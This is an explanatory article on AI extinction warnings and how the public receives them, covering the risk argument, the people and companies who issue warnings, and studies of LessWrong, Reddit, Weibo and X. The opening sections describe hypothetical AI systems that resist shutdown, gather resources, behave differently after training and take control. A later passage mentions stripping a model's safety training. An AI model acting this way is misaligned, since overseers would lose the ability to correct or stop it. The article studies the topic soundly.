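# AI extinction warnings as a fringe or conspiratorial subject: online forums, apocalyptic narratives, news coverage and public opinion

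## What the extinction warnings claim, and what "fringe" and "conspiracy theory" mean

Some people who study and build artificial intelligence warn that it could kill everyone or permanently take control of the future from humans. Researchers call this existential risk from AI. An extinction warning is a public statement that AI could cause human extinction, whoever makes it and for whatever reason. For decades such warnings had a small audience, mostly on internet forums and in a few university institutes. They reached a mass audience after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Many people who now see them online take them for a fringe belief, the creed of a doomsday cult or a cover story for a plot.

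### The argument in steps

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, so the same system could keep a company's books, write its software and draft its contracts. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field, including mathematics and military strategy. *Superintelligent AI*, the home page of the campaign group ControlAI, instead defines superintelligence by power, as AI stronger than any individual, company or nation.

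*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the usual argument for that risk, which starts from the difficulty of telling a machine what you want. King Midas had a similar problem when he wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's modern version, a superintelligent system told to make as many paperclips as possible turns the Earth and everyone on it into a paperclip factory.

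The next step in the argument is that machines with very different goals would pursue them by some of the same means. A machine can't make paperclips or cure diseases once it is switched off, so whatever its task, it has a reason to keep running, gather resources and stop people from changing its goal. The machine then becomes more capable than its makers. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than people at all such work would design even better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". On this account, by the time people notice that something is wrong and try to switch the system off, it will have foreseen the attempt.

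Burden (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, recounts a result by Soares and colleagues on why it is hard to build a machine that has no incentive to interfere with its off switch. If the designers give shutdown too low a value in the system's scoring of outcomes, the system resists it. If they set the value too high, the system has a reason to make its overseers press the button. If they make the system exactly indifferent to shutdown, it has a reason to take large risks and force a shutdown unless things go very well.

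Critics dispute particular steps of the argument. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell doesn't believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. Bostrom's reply is the "orthogonality thesis", a conjecture that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Burden points out that the classic version of the argument treats an advanced AI as a machine that maximises a score, although humans are intelligent and don't obviously do that. Even without a runaway machine, people could cause extinction by using AI to make a pathogen or some other weapon of mass destruction.

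In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) call a risk catastrophic if it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but allows recovery, and existential if humanity could never recover. Permanent disempowerment is therefore an existential risk even if people survive it. Swoboda and colleagues prefer to reserve "existential risk" for extinction, since the public argument is mostly about that.

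### Who gives the warning, and with what numbers

The difference matters for reading one of the starkest recent statements, which came from Paul Christiano, who once led work at OpenAI on making AI do what people intend and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. He opened a lecture series in Toronto in November 2026 by announcing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems with their own goals would be in control and a person would be no more able to stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. Christiano thought it "reasonably likely" that many people would die, but on this account a takeover that killed nobody would still end human self-determination. The host, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks and a Nobel laureate, said at the same event that superintelligence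 is closer than expected (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*).

Companies make the warning too, in more guarded language. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, wrote in its October 2026 investor prospectus that "concerns have been raised both within our organization" and outside it that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (quoted in ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). Anthropic reports these concerns without quite endorsing them, and companies going public have to list their risks. But Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, found no company in modern history that had gone so far.

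The campaign group ControlAI warns that superintelligence could arrive before 2030 and cause human extinction, and it counts more than 125 UK lawmakers as supporters. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank, runs a petition to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and strong public support for building it. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists signatories including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. The sentence they endorsed does not mention extinction, so a signature isn't by itself an extinction warning. However, BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call* quotes the letter as warning of "potential human extinction".

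People in this debate often attach numbers to their beliefs. An AI timeline is a forecast of when AGI or superintelligence will arrive, and it should be stated as probabilities over dates. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, Christiano gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slows down. That leaves a two-thirds chance that it takes longer or never comes, so a year without superintelligence would not refute the forecast. The futurist Ray Kurzweil instead predicts a single date for runaway progress, 2045, and he will be wrong if it hasn't arrived by then.

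The other number is p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). Christiano's figure for a takeover was about 10% for the next year alone, and in Toronto it was "something like a coin flip" over three years if development continues as fast as possible. The three numbers cover different periods, Hubinger's concerns deaths rather than control, and the coin flip assumes that nobody slows down, so readers can learn very little from a p(doom) without knowing its event, deadline and conditions.

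### From mailing lists to mass attention

The worry is older than the field that studies it. In his 1965 paper, Good made human safety depend on the machine being "docile enough", and in 1993 the novelist Vernor Vinge wrote of the "physical extinction of the human race". Burden relates that the astronomer Martin Rees, discussing Vinge and Kurzweil in his book *Our Final Century*, placed them "at the very edge (or even beyond) the visionary fringe" and compared belief in a coming technological singularity to belief in the Rapture. The subject was thus called fringe and religious when it had almost no institutions, and it still faces both charges.

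Those came in the 2000s. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to build a safe superintelligence, and it only later concentrated on the dangers of one. The discussion took place on small mailing lists and, from 2009, on LessWrong, which *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) describes as a "rationalist online forum". Scholars of religion have studied LessWrong for its end-of-the-world thought experiments. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, the discussion overlapped heavily with transhumanism, the movement to overcome human biological limits through technology. In 2005 Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which gave the subject academic respectability.

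Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014 and became a bestseller. Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk also issued warnings that year. Rees had co-founded a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk in 2012, with AI as its main topic according to *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019). His position had changed considerably since his remark about the visionary fringe, but most AI researchers did not come to share his concern. *Diary of a Doomer*, a memoir by an AI safety researcher, takes its title from the usually hostile label for people who think AI catastrophe likely. It describes how, around 2014, colleagues dismissed Bostrom's book as "philosophy" and ignored the warnings of Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's main textbook, because he belonged to an older school of AI. Around 2016 people stopped mocking the subject and became polite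 about it. When strangers at conferences heard that the memoirist worked on stopping AI from killing everyone, they would say "that's cool" and change the subject, and the memoirist felt "treated like I'm in a cult". As late as 2020, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) reported no technical research agenda known to its authors that discussed existential risk from AI explicitly and at length.

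Swoboda and colleagues think that ChatGPT drew interest and money into AI, and that the resulting faster development made more people worry about extinction. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely, and that month hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement on extinction. The petition against superintelligence, released on 22 October 2025, soon had almost 65,000 signatures by the Future of Life Institute's own count.

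### Three meanings of "fringe"

A belief can be fringe because few people hold it, because few experts hold it, or because it is embarrassing to say aloud. Beliefs often meet one of these criteria without meeting the others. Many people believe in ghosts, for example, but would not mention it in a job interview. Few people have a view on string theory, and those who do can defend it without embarrassment.

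Finding out how many people believe that AI could cause extinction requires a survey of a representative sample, not a petition, because people who sign petitions select themselves. No single survey question is enough, either. A prompted question names AI as a possible threat and asks for a choice, a rating or a probability, while an open-recall question asks people to name risks in their own words. Someone may agree that AI is a threat when prompted but not think of it when asked to name risks. This gap has to do with salience, which is how high an issue ranks among the things people care or vote about, rather than what they believe about it.

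Measuring expert opinion also requires a survey, and the result can depend heavily on who counts as an expert. The researchers who dismissed Russell were in effect excluding a textbook author from that group. Surveys of AI researchers exist, but a survey of machine-learning engineers and a survey of people who work on AI safety measure different things.

Other evidence shows whether people find the warning embarrassing to express, such as how colleagues react, how people hedge when they post, and what they say privately but not on the record. The memoir is evidence of embarrassment, though it comes from one person with a stake in the story. Anthropic's prospectus points the other way. It shows that by October 2026 a company could put the words in front of investors, though not how many people believe the warning. Answering "it's fringe" with a list of Nobel laureates likewise shows that respectable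 people give the warning, but very little about how many other people agree.

### Conspiracy theories and how to test for one

Benjamin Dow, who studies belief in conspiracy theories at Southern Methodist University, applied the term "conspiracy theory" to AI in *Don't let reasonable fear about AI's harms slip*, published in The Skeptic in November 2026. He defines a conspiracy theory as an explanation of events as the product of a secret plot by powerful people with harmful aims. Such theories can be true, because organisations do coordinate in secret, hide damaging information and mislead the public.

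Some conspiracies have been real, including Watergate and the 1605 plot by Guy Fawkes and a few others to blow up the English Parliament. Many philosophers therefore prefer a neutral definition, on which any explanation that cites a conspiracy is a conspiracy theory and should be judged on its evidence. *What Is a Conspiracy Theory?* argues for more suspicion, partly because many of these theories are "self-sealing", meaning that believers attribute contrary evidence to the conspirators. The neutral definition is also broad enough to cover an explanation of a surprise party, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conspiracy Theories* points out. Dow's definition excludes this case because it requires powerful actors and harmful aims.

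Dow argues that suspicion becomes a problem when people explain something by a hidden plan alone, leaving no room for other causes, and treat contrary evidence as further proof. These two habits make a usable test. Dow's example is the belief that companies are developing AI to eliminate jobs so that citizens come to depend on a basic income from the state. It is reasonable to fear job losses and to suspect that companies withhold information, but the belief goes wrong when it treats the plot as the only reason AI exists.

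Real conspirators hide their tracks, so missing evidence is what we would expect if a conspiracy theory were true. Philosophers who study these theories therefore mostly don't use unfalsifiability as a test on its own. As a compromise, the philosopher Brian Keeley proposes that a theory loses credibility when a diligent search finds nothing and similar searches in similar cases have succeeded. The suspicions about Watergate passed that sort of test, because reporters who suspected a plot made predictions about the people involved and the predictions came true.

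By this test, the basic extinction argument is not a conspiracy theory, because it requires no secret plan or villain. Grey and Segerie stress that an AI's goals can go wrong "despite good human intentions", and the companies say openly what they are trying to build. But some versions of the argument can look self-sealing. They hold that a dangerous system might behave well in training and show different priorities once it is in use, so good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. A believer could use this to dismiss any contrary evidence, so a careful proponent has to say what evidence would count against the claim.

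### Three charges that get confused

Calling the warnings a fringe belief implies that the people who hold it are few, unqualified or odd. It also assumes that they believe what they say.

People who call the warnings a plot deny this. The memoirist complains of critics who now treat concern about extinction as a "corporate scam", and Donald Trump has called warnings about rogue AI a "hoax". This charge is hard to reconcile with the charge that the warnings are fringe, since a plot needs powerful people behind it and a fringe usually has few. A milder criticism, the distraction argument, is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI is doing now. That is a claim about effects, and it becomes a claim about a plot only when someone adds that the distraction is deliberate and concealed.

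The remaining belief is that AI is a tool in a plot, as in Dow's example of the basic-income scheme. People who hold it may sound like the researchers who warn of extinction, since both groups say that AI is a grave danger and that its makers should stop. But the researchers warn of a disaster that nobody wants, while these people believe somebody planned it. A forum post saying that the elites are building AI to get rid of the rest of us is therefore not evidence that its writer has heard of the paperclip factory, let alone been persuaded by it.

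## What people write about AI risk on LessWrong and Reddit

Researchers have sorted millions of online posts about AI by subject and tone. On LessWrong, the forum where much of the extinction argument developed, the end of humanity is an ordinary topic. On Reddit, which hosts thousands of forums called subreddits, people write far more about jobs, fake content and misbehaving chatbots than about extinction. Both findings depend heavily on how the researchers collected the posts. The largest Reddit study filtered out calm discussion of hypothetical harms, which includes many arguments about extinction.

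### Who writes on LessWrong, and who decides what gets read

LessWrong's members are quite different from the general public. In the site's 2023 survey, the median age was 29, about 89% of respondents were male at birth, 57% worked in computing and two-thirds were atheists. Only 558 people answered, though the site gets close to 1.7 million visits a month, so these figures describe the keener members.

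The forum's rules also affect what a researcher will find there. Moderators review every newcomer's first contribution. Readers then vote posts and comments up or down, and the votes add up to a score called karma. Members with more karma cast stronger votes, so established members have more say over what others see. Members tend to reward long arguments, explicit probabilities and a fair reading of opponents. A short post that only declares everyone doomed, or only mocks people who believe that, will probably be poorly received.

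On Reddit every vote counts the same, and each subreddit sets its own rules. A highly rated LessWrong post about extinction is therefore good evidence that the subject is respectable on LessWrong, but very little evidence of whether its author could raise it on a general technology forum without embarrassment.

### Two kinds of risk on LessWrong

One analysis of LessWrong covers the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. The researchers collected posts with the site's tags for AI risk and alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend. They began by reading 20 posts and comments, then read six long posts more closely, and concluded that the writers were describing two different dangers.

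They called one of them "abstract" risk, in which the danger comes from the AI itself, as in the story of the paperclip factory. In one post, which the researchers chose because it was especially vivid, the writer argued that if you picked a plan at random from all the plans that would achieve some superhumanly ambitious goal, carrying it out would very probably kill everyone. The argument does not depend on the AI being malicious or self-aware.

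The other was "tangible" risk, in which people misuse existing systems. One post reported that its authors had used a single graphics processor and less than $200 to strip the safety training from Llama 2, a model that anyone can download. The word "actor" in such posts mostly referred to human "bad actors", although the researchers had expected it to refer to AI systems that act on their own.

The labels are slightly misleading. "Tangible risk" includes help with malware and bombs, so it isn't necessarily mild, and a writer who moves from discussing extinction to discussing tangible risks may still believe in the risk of extinction.

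### How the classifier worked

The researchers ended up with 884 posts, some more than 20 pages long, so they built a program to sort them instead of reading them all. They wrote 32 example sentences for each kind of risk. One abstract example describes nanobots taking apart all the matter on Earth to make paperclips, and one tangible example describes tricking ChatGPT into producing harmful content.

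The program then turned each sentence and each post into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. To compare two lists, *a* and *b*, the program calculated their cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. This sum is divided by the lengths of the two lists, so only their direction counts. A result of 1 means the lists point in the same direction, and a result near 0 means the texts have little in common.

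Each post received a score for each kind of risk, which combined its similarity to the closest of the 32 examples with its average similarity to all of them:

score = 0.7 × best match + 0.3 × average match

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a post describes a chatbot that helped a teenager write a computer virus. Its best match among the tangible examples is 0.50 and its average is 0.20, so its tangible score is 0.35 + 0.06 = 0.41. Its best match among the abstract examples is 0.40 and its average is 0.10, so its abstract score is 0.28 + 0.03 = 0.31. The tangible score is higher, so the program labels the post tangible, with a "confidence" of 0.41. Subtracting the abstract score from the tangible score gives a "tangible lean" of +0.10. A negative number would mean that the post leans towards abstract risk.

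The program could process only 512 tokens at a time, which is a few hundred words, so it split longer posts into pieces and averaged their scores. A post with one alarming paragraph in 20 pages would get a low score for alarm. More fundamentally, cosine similarity measures what a text is about but not whether the writer agrees with it. A careful refutation of the paperclip story would score much like the story itself, so the scores can't be used to count how many writers believe it.

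To check the program, three people independently labelled 40 of the posts and then agreed on an answer for each. The program matched that answer for 34 posts (85%), but with a sample this small, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 93%. Half of its mistakes were on posts with confidence below 0.25. The labellers agreed with each other only about 80% of the time, which suggests that many posts are hard to classify. This lower figure doesn't show that the program is better than a person, because an agreed answer is easier to match than another individual's opinion.

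### What changed after ChatGPT

By the simplest count, the share of posts about tangible risks rose from 28.5% in the year before ChatGPT to 39.5% in the year after. About six in ten posts were still about abstract risks, the forum's original concern.

The researchers preferred a stricter measure, which excluded every post with confidence below 0.35 and left 55% of the total. The average lean of the remaining posts moved 0.044 towards tangible risk from the year before to the year after. Dividing that shift by the typical spread between posts gives an effect size (Cohen's *d*) of 0.41. The researchers call this medium-to-large, but by the usual convention 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. With an effect of 0.41, a random post from the later year would lean more towards tangible risk than a random post from the earlier year about 61% of the time.

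The shift after GPT-4's release in March 2023 was smaller, with an effect size of 0.29, and was not statistically significant when the researchers kept only the posts with the highest confidence. Every post written after GPT-4's release also came after ChatGPT's, so this second comparison may partly reflect the earlier shift.

The researchers also asked whether LessWrong had split into two camps. They concluded that it had not, because 94% of authors had written about both kinds of risk. But the collection contained about 900 posts by 454 authors, an average of about two each, so 94% of them could have written a separate post on each kind only if almost everybody had written exactly two. More likely, a single post could count towards both kinds. When the researchers compared only the clearest posts, the overlap fell to 2.3%. The data support the view that most posts mix the two subjects,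 which also fits with the trouble that the human labellers had. The data are weaker evidence that individual authors move back and forth between the subjects.

### Reddit in early 2026

The closest thing to a study of what Reddit users mean by "AI safety" is an analysis of posts from 29 January to 1 March 2026. The analyst collected 7,178 posts, removed those from off-topic subreddits, and used a program to group the remaining 6,374 by similarity of meaning. The analyst then read through the groups and identified 23 coherent subjects, including job losses, regulation, distrust of AI companies, synthetic content, technical safety, business use and whether an AI could be a person. The largest group held about 10% of the posts, so no single subject dominated the discussion.

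A second program rated the tone of each post. The most negative groups of posts were about people losing jobs to AI, machine-generated spam, loss of trust in particular companies, cheating in schools and the displacement of artists. None of these groups was about extinction. Posts about regulation or business use were close to neutral.

The result depends on the search terms, so it doesn't show that Redditors worry little about extinction. The analyst used 40 terms, among them "AI safety", "EU AI Act", "red teaming LLM" and "AI replace jobs". Searching for "AI replace jobs" more or less guarantees a group of unhappy posts about job losses, since people whose jobs are safe have little reason to use the phrase. Searching for "EU AI Act" brings in news and legal advice, which tend to be neutral. Someone who writes "they're building a thing that will kill us all" uses none of these terms and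 may never enter the sample. A list with more words for extinction and fewer for employment would have produced different groups and perhaps a different order. To find out what share of Reddit's talk about AI concerns extinction, a researcher would have to sample at random from all posts that mention AI.

Some of the distrust of AI companies in the early 2026 sample was probably anger about one product. In February 2026, OpenAI permanently retired GPT-4o, a chatbot model to which many users had become attached. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) found a spike that month in posts grieving for lost AI companions. But the mood towards OpenAI had already been getting worse. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), which tracks Reddit posts about chatbots, found that the negative share of posts about OpenAI rose from 27% in late 2022 to 46% in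 late 2025. Posts about one other company became more favourable between late 2023 and late 2025, so people weren't simply turning against AI.

Tone is also a poor guide to belief. Sentiment analysis may rate a calm estimate of a 20% chance of extinction as neutral and an angry complaint about a chatbot's essay on *Hamlet* as negative. Negative posts can even come from people who think the danger is absurd. *Excitements and Concerns in the Post-ChatGPT Era* (Qi, Pan and colleagues, 2023), a University of Rochester study, gives as its example of negative sentiment a comment that GPT-4 only tosses words around and that AI is "just another marketing buzzword". The commenter doesn't seem to expect a superintelligence to take over.

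### The first months after ChatGPT

Qi and colleagues collected 33,912 comments from 388 subreddits between ChatGPT's release and 8 June 2023. They searched for 14 terms, all names of products, companies or the technology itself, so unlike the 2026 analyst, they did not search for particular worries. Their program found 232 topics. The largest, with 1,488 comments, was whether AI is conscious or intelligent. Games, prompts, the AI industry, art and jobs were also in the top ten.

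Extinction was not among the ten largest topics. The tenth had 581 comments, so a separate extinction topic, if there was one, had at most about 1.7% of the total. Some discussion of extinction could fall under broader topics, such as AGI or AI's potential impact on society. The data collection also ended little more than a week after researchers and executives signed the one-sentence statement on extinction, too early to capture much of the response.

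The study is more useful for comparing forums. The largest source of comments was r/singularity, a subreddit about runaway technological progress that had more than 955,000 members. Positive comments outnumbered negative ones there, as they did on r/ChatGPT and the stock-trading forum r/wallstreetbets. Negative comments were more common on r/technology, r/Futurology and r/slatestarcodex, a forum for readers of a blog popular with the LessWrong crowd. Forums full of people who take superintelligence seriously can thus be cheerful or gloomy, and people who expect the technology soon don't necessarily dread it.

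Qi and colleagues also report that technology forums are more polarised than others, because comments there contained more words for both positive and negative emotions. That could just mean that people on those forums write more emotionally. The "non-tech" forums in the comparison were r/Futurology, r/wallstreetbets and r/slatestarcodex, which don't represent ordinary people with no interest in technology.

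### The largest study, and what its filter removed

Rowe and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, started with 5.7 million posts from 1,000 subreddits, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They used one of Google's AI models to pick out the posts about harm from AI, about 575,000 in total. The model then proposed 12 broad categories and 47 narrower ones and assigned the posts to them. A post could belong to several categories. The biggest broad category was user frustration, with 45% of posts, followed by false or inaccurate output with 16% and psychological distress with 14%.

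None of the 47 is about extinction. The closest is "AI-Induced Anxiety and Existential Distress", one of four kinds of psychological distress. The other three are addiction to AI, grief for discontinued companions and severe mental health crises, so fear of extinction can account for only part of that 14%. "Existential distress" is also ambiguous, because it could include a crisis about a career.

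This absence doesn't show how often Redditors discuss extinction, because the researchers told the filter to keep posts about hypothetical harms only if they clearly expressed anxiety, dread or distress. The filter could keep a frightened post about extinction but would exclude a calm argument that superintelligence will probably kill everyone. The rule suited the project, which was meant to detect harms that people are suffering now.

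The model then built its categories from the 20,000 most common of about 43,000 ideas in the posts, so rarer subjects were less likely to get a category. When the researchers compared their list with the MIT AI Risk Repository, an expert list of 24 kinds of risk, they found that three were missing from theirs, including the concentration of power. Some posts discussed the missing subjects, but too few to form categories. More than 70% of all the posts described harm to the person writing. People tend to use Reddit this way, which makes extinction less likely to come up, because no one can describe it from experience.

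Two of the researchers checked a sample of the posts the filter had kept and found that about 30% were not about harm from AI. The researchers had accepted some irrelevant posts in order to miss as few real cases as possible.

*AI as a threat?* (2025) examines fear of losing one's job to AI, using posts from 2009 to 2024 in 72 Reddit forums for particular professions, from actuaries to firefighters. Many people worried that AI would replace them, and a growing number used it at work. Those whose jobs involved a lot of mathematics and problem-solving worried less. The study shows how specific the fear of AI can be, but it doesn't measure how many people in these professions expect AI to cause human extinction.

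### Two forums for people already worried

Extinction is a much more common topic on forums about the dangers of AI. For *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026) collected 2,428 posts written between 2023 and 2025 on two subreddits. r/AIDangers is mainly about existential, social and technological risks, and r/ChatbotAddiction is for people trying to stop talking to chatbots. The researchers used language models to assign each post a main theme from a list of 14.

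"Alignment, existential and agentic risks" came third, with 146 posts (12.3%), behind addiction (14.9%) and relapse and recovery (12.9%). However, the published breakdown adds up to only 1,185 posts, less than half of the number collected. The 146 posts would be 6% of the whole collection.

Zhu and colleagues don't report the two forums separately, so their figures don't show how common existential risk is as a theme on r/AIDangers alone. The posts about relapse presumably come almost entirely from r/ChatbotAddiction. If we make a rough correction by setting aside the four themes that deal with addiction, recovery, coping and mental health, existential risk is the largest remaining theme, with 20% of posts. It may well be the main subject on r/AIDangers, though economic disruption, ethics and policy, and misinformation are also common.

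A program that detects emotions found the most fear in posts about control, which include those about extinction, and in posts about technical risk. Sadness and disgust were highest in posts about addiction and mental health. In the early 2026 analysis, the gloomiest posts were about jobs and spam, but that analysis covered different forums and measured overall gloom rather than fear, so the results don't conflict.

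One person became "genuinely terrified" after listening to experts on AI risk, and was panicking about dying young. Others rejected the premise of the warnings, even though the collection was drawn from forums about the harms of AI. One of them wrote that "we ain't building intelligence here".

### X, Weibo and the boards nobody has measured

Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, gathered 1.39 million tweets about AI from 2018 onwards. Their collection stops on 20 April 2023 because Twitter (now X) shut down the access that researchers had been using, so it ends before the extinction statement and most of the public argument that followed. They concentrated on verified accounts, which then belonged largely to public figures, journalists and organisations. A trial with unverified accounts gave similar but messier results.

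Anthis and colleagues combined the tweets with newspaper articles and 57 interviews with people who work in AI. They identified three main debates, about how to build AI, whether it has anything like a mind, and how to use it. The third centers on whether to slow AI down or speed it up. People can want a slowdown because they fear extinction, but also because they worry about jobs or copyright.

Extinction was a minority subject on the Chinese platform Weibo, as it was on Reddit. In *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China*, Lai, Ran and colleagues (2026) sorted 152,485 Weibo posts about AI's effects on society, written between January 2023 and September 2024, into 12 topics. Work and productivity came up in 37% of the posts. Long-term and existential risk was a separate topic but not one of the six largest, so it came up in fewer than 11.3%. About 62% of the posts on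 it were negative, compared with 83% of those on misinformation and deepfakes, which are harms that people could already see. Lai and colleagues found no clear change in attitudes over the period once they allowed for changes in subject.

*Exploring Societal Concerns and Perceptions of AI* (2025) compares the keywords of YouTube videos about AI with their views, likes and numbers of comments. Videos about ethical and existential risks drew a lot of engagement. However, the study doesn't analyse what the comments say, and many comments on a video about extinction could come from people mocking the idea. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks down the arguments of podcast guests. Seven arguments from six speakers included the idea that AI makes humans obsolete and replaces them as the dominant species. The speakers were invited guests, so their arguments are weak evidence of what the audience thinks.

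The biggest gap in the research is that no published study appears to have measured what people write about AI extinction on r/conspiracy or 4chan, the first places one would look for conspiracy theories. The same appears true of r/collapse, where people discuss the breakdown of civilisation, and Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. Researchers have studied some of these communities for other reasons. *The Ethics of Generative AI in Anonymous Spaces* (2025) looks at how users of 4chan's politics board make and share AI images, including extremist propaganda. *Among Us* (2025) analyses the language of conspiracy theorists when they post on mainstream parts of Reddit, but not their opinions about AI. Individual threads that call the extinction warnings a plot are easy to find, but it is not known how common they are on conspiracy boards, or whether people there are more likely to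 reject the warnings or to adopt them.

### Readers, jokes, deleted posts and bots

Most people who use a forum never post on it. The two subreddits that Zhu and colleagues studied had more than 26,500 members together but produced only 2,428 posts over about three years. Members who don't post may agree with those who do, or may have joined out of curiosity and stopped reading. Counting posts also gives extra weight to people who write a lot. In the Rochester data, 249 people wrote the 1,227 comments from r/aiwars (a forum for arguments about AI art), or about five each, while 1,864 people wrote the 2,440 comments from r/technology, or about 1.3 each.

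Several of the studies also leave out replies, which is where ridicule usually appears. Rowe and colleagues excluded comments, and so did the program that sorted the LessWrong posts. If someone posts a warning about extinction and 200 people reply with jokes about the Terminator, a study of posts records one warning and no jokes. The jokes would be better evidence of whether the warnings are embarrassing to express.

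Jokes are hard to classify even when a study includes them. Someone who writes "I, for one, welcome our new robot overlords" may be frightened, bored or making fun of people who are frightened. Human readers often disagree about such lines, and a program that looks for similar vocabulary will tend to label them all as being about AI takeover.

Moderators remove posts, users delete them, and Weibo also censors political material. The collection that Rowe and colleagues drew on respects deletions, which rightly protects privacy but leaves no trace of the deleted posts. If the moderators of a technology forum routinely took down threads about extinction or secret plots, the data would look as though nobody had raised the subject.

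Finally, bots write some posts. Qi and colleagues removed bots by looking for repeated patterns, which works for copied spam but not for a language model that words every comment differently. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) examines a social network on which only AI agents post. Of roughly 210 posts there that expressed fear, 41 were about existential anxiety and seven were apocalyptic. If the same posts appeared on Reddit, a researcher could not reliably tell from the wording whether a frightened person had written them.

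## Explanations of the warnings as hype, distraction or a plot

Forum posts can show that people reject the extinction warnings, but they rarely explain why anyone would issue an insincere or untrue warning. Critics have offered six main explanations. Fear might sell AI, distract from the harms AI does now, or help large companies win rules that small ones can't afford to follow. The warnings might also be the work of a few rich donors, a pretext for global control, or the product of an ideology that took hold in Silicon Valley. These explanations don't fit together well, because people who issue warnings as advertising needn't believe them, while the ideology explanation assumes that people believe them too firmly.

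Knowing someone's motives also doesn't settle whether AI is dangerous. A smoke-alarm salesman has a reason to exaggerate the risk of fire, but the risk is still real. Motives do affect how much weight a warning deserves, which is a reason to ask what evidence supports each explanation and what would count against it. Suspicion fails Dow's test when it leaves no room for other causes and treats contrary evidence as further proof.

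### Fear as advertising

An executive who says that a product might end the world also implies that it is extraordinarily powerful. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don't believe AI will kill us all*, calls such proclamations "a tried-and-true way to build market hype". This explanation dates back to at least 2023. During the fraud trial of the cryptocurrency founder Sam Bankman-Fried that year, New Lines Magazine observed that he and Elon Musk were among the biggest proponents of the idea of an AI apocalypse, and suggested that their warnings kept their names in the press.

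Other critics trace the advertising to the idea that there is a mind inside the machine. In 2022 Google fired an engineer, Blake Lemoine, who claimed that its chatbot was sentient. Stewartson (2026), in *AI could kill all humans!*, approves of the firing and complains that OpenAI and Anthropic instead embraced the myth and built on it. Chongwei Chen, who runs a software company in Wyoming, told Moneywise that he had seen executives call their AI safety posts "investor catnip". He didn't name them, so this is weak evidence about the leading AI companies.

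The best reply to the claim that fear sells AI comes from The Obsolete Newsletter, in which a freelance journalist reviewed in late 2024 what the heads of the largest technology companies had said about extinction. If fear sold AI, these executives should have been spreading it. Musk was the only current leader who explicitly called AI an existential risk. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon thought the danger "overhyped". Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train large models, compared AI to a microwave oven. Nvidia's value had risen by 701% in two years without Huang warning of extinction.

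The journalist also found that the people who did warn had started doing so before they had much to sell. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, almost a year before OpenAI's founding, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He became more optimistic as OpenAI grew, and in 2023 he said he didn't think we were all going to go extinct. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also began to emphasize the benefits more.

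However, a start-up may need people to fear AI more than Nvidia does. One reader replied that Altman appears to have talked up the danger to win support for OpenAI, which began as a safety organisation, and then dropped the subject once it got in the way of profit. The journalist largely agreed that some people had exploited the fear, and thought OpenAI had gained the most from it, but guessed that Altman had believed his warning in 2015.

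Later events don't settle whether the warnings were hype. In September 2026 Altman, Amodei and Musk all called for a slowdown, which doesn't fit well with the claim that they no longer needed to raise alarm. *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) acknowledges that AI stocks fell during those days, so if the warnings were meant to excite investors, they didn't work very well. However, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it may have had a commercial reason to look important.

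The claim that the warnings are advertising is ordinary criticism as long as its supporters say what they expect to see, such as more warnings when companies need money. It stops being testable when they count Altman's 2015 warning as fundraising, his 2023 reassurance as salesmanship and his renewed 2026 warning as hype, because then nothing an executive says publicly could count as evidence of sincerity.

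### Distraction from present harms

Critics can call the warnings a distraction without claiming that anyone is lying. Lennard sets aside what the executives believe and argues that discussing extinction is a "highly convenient" way to avoid dealing with the damage AI already does. Her examples include data centers and military uses. Tenbarge lists pollution, fake nude images and disinformation.

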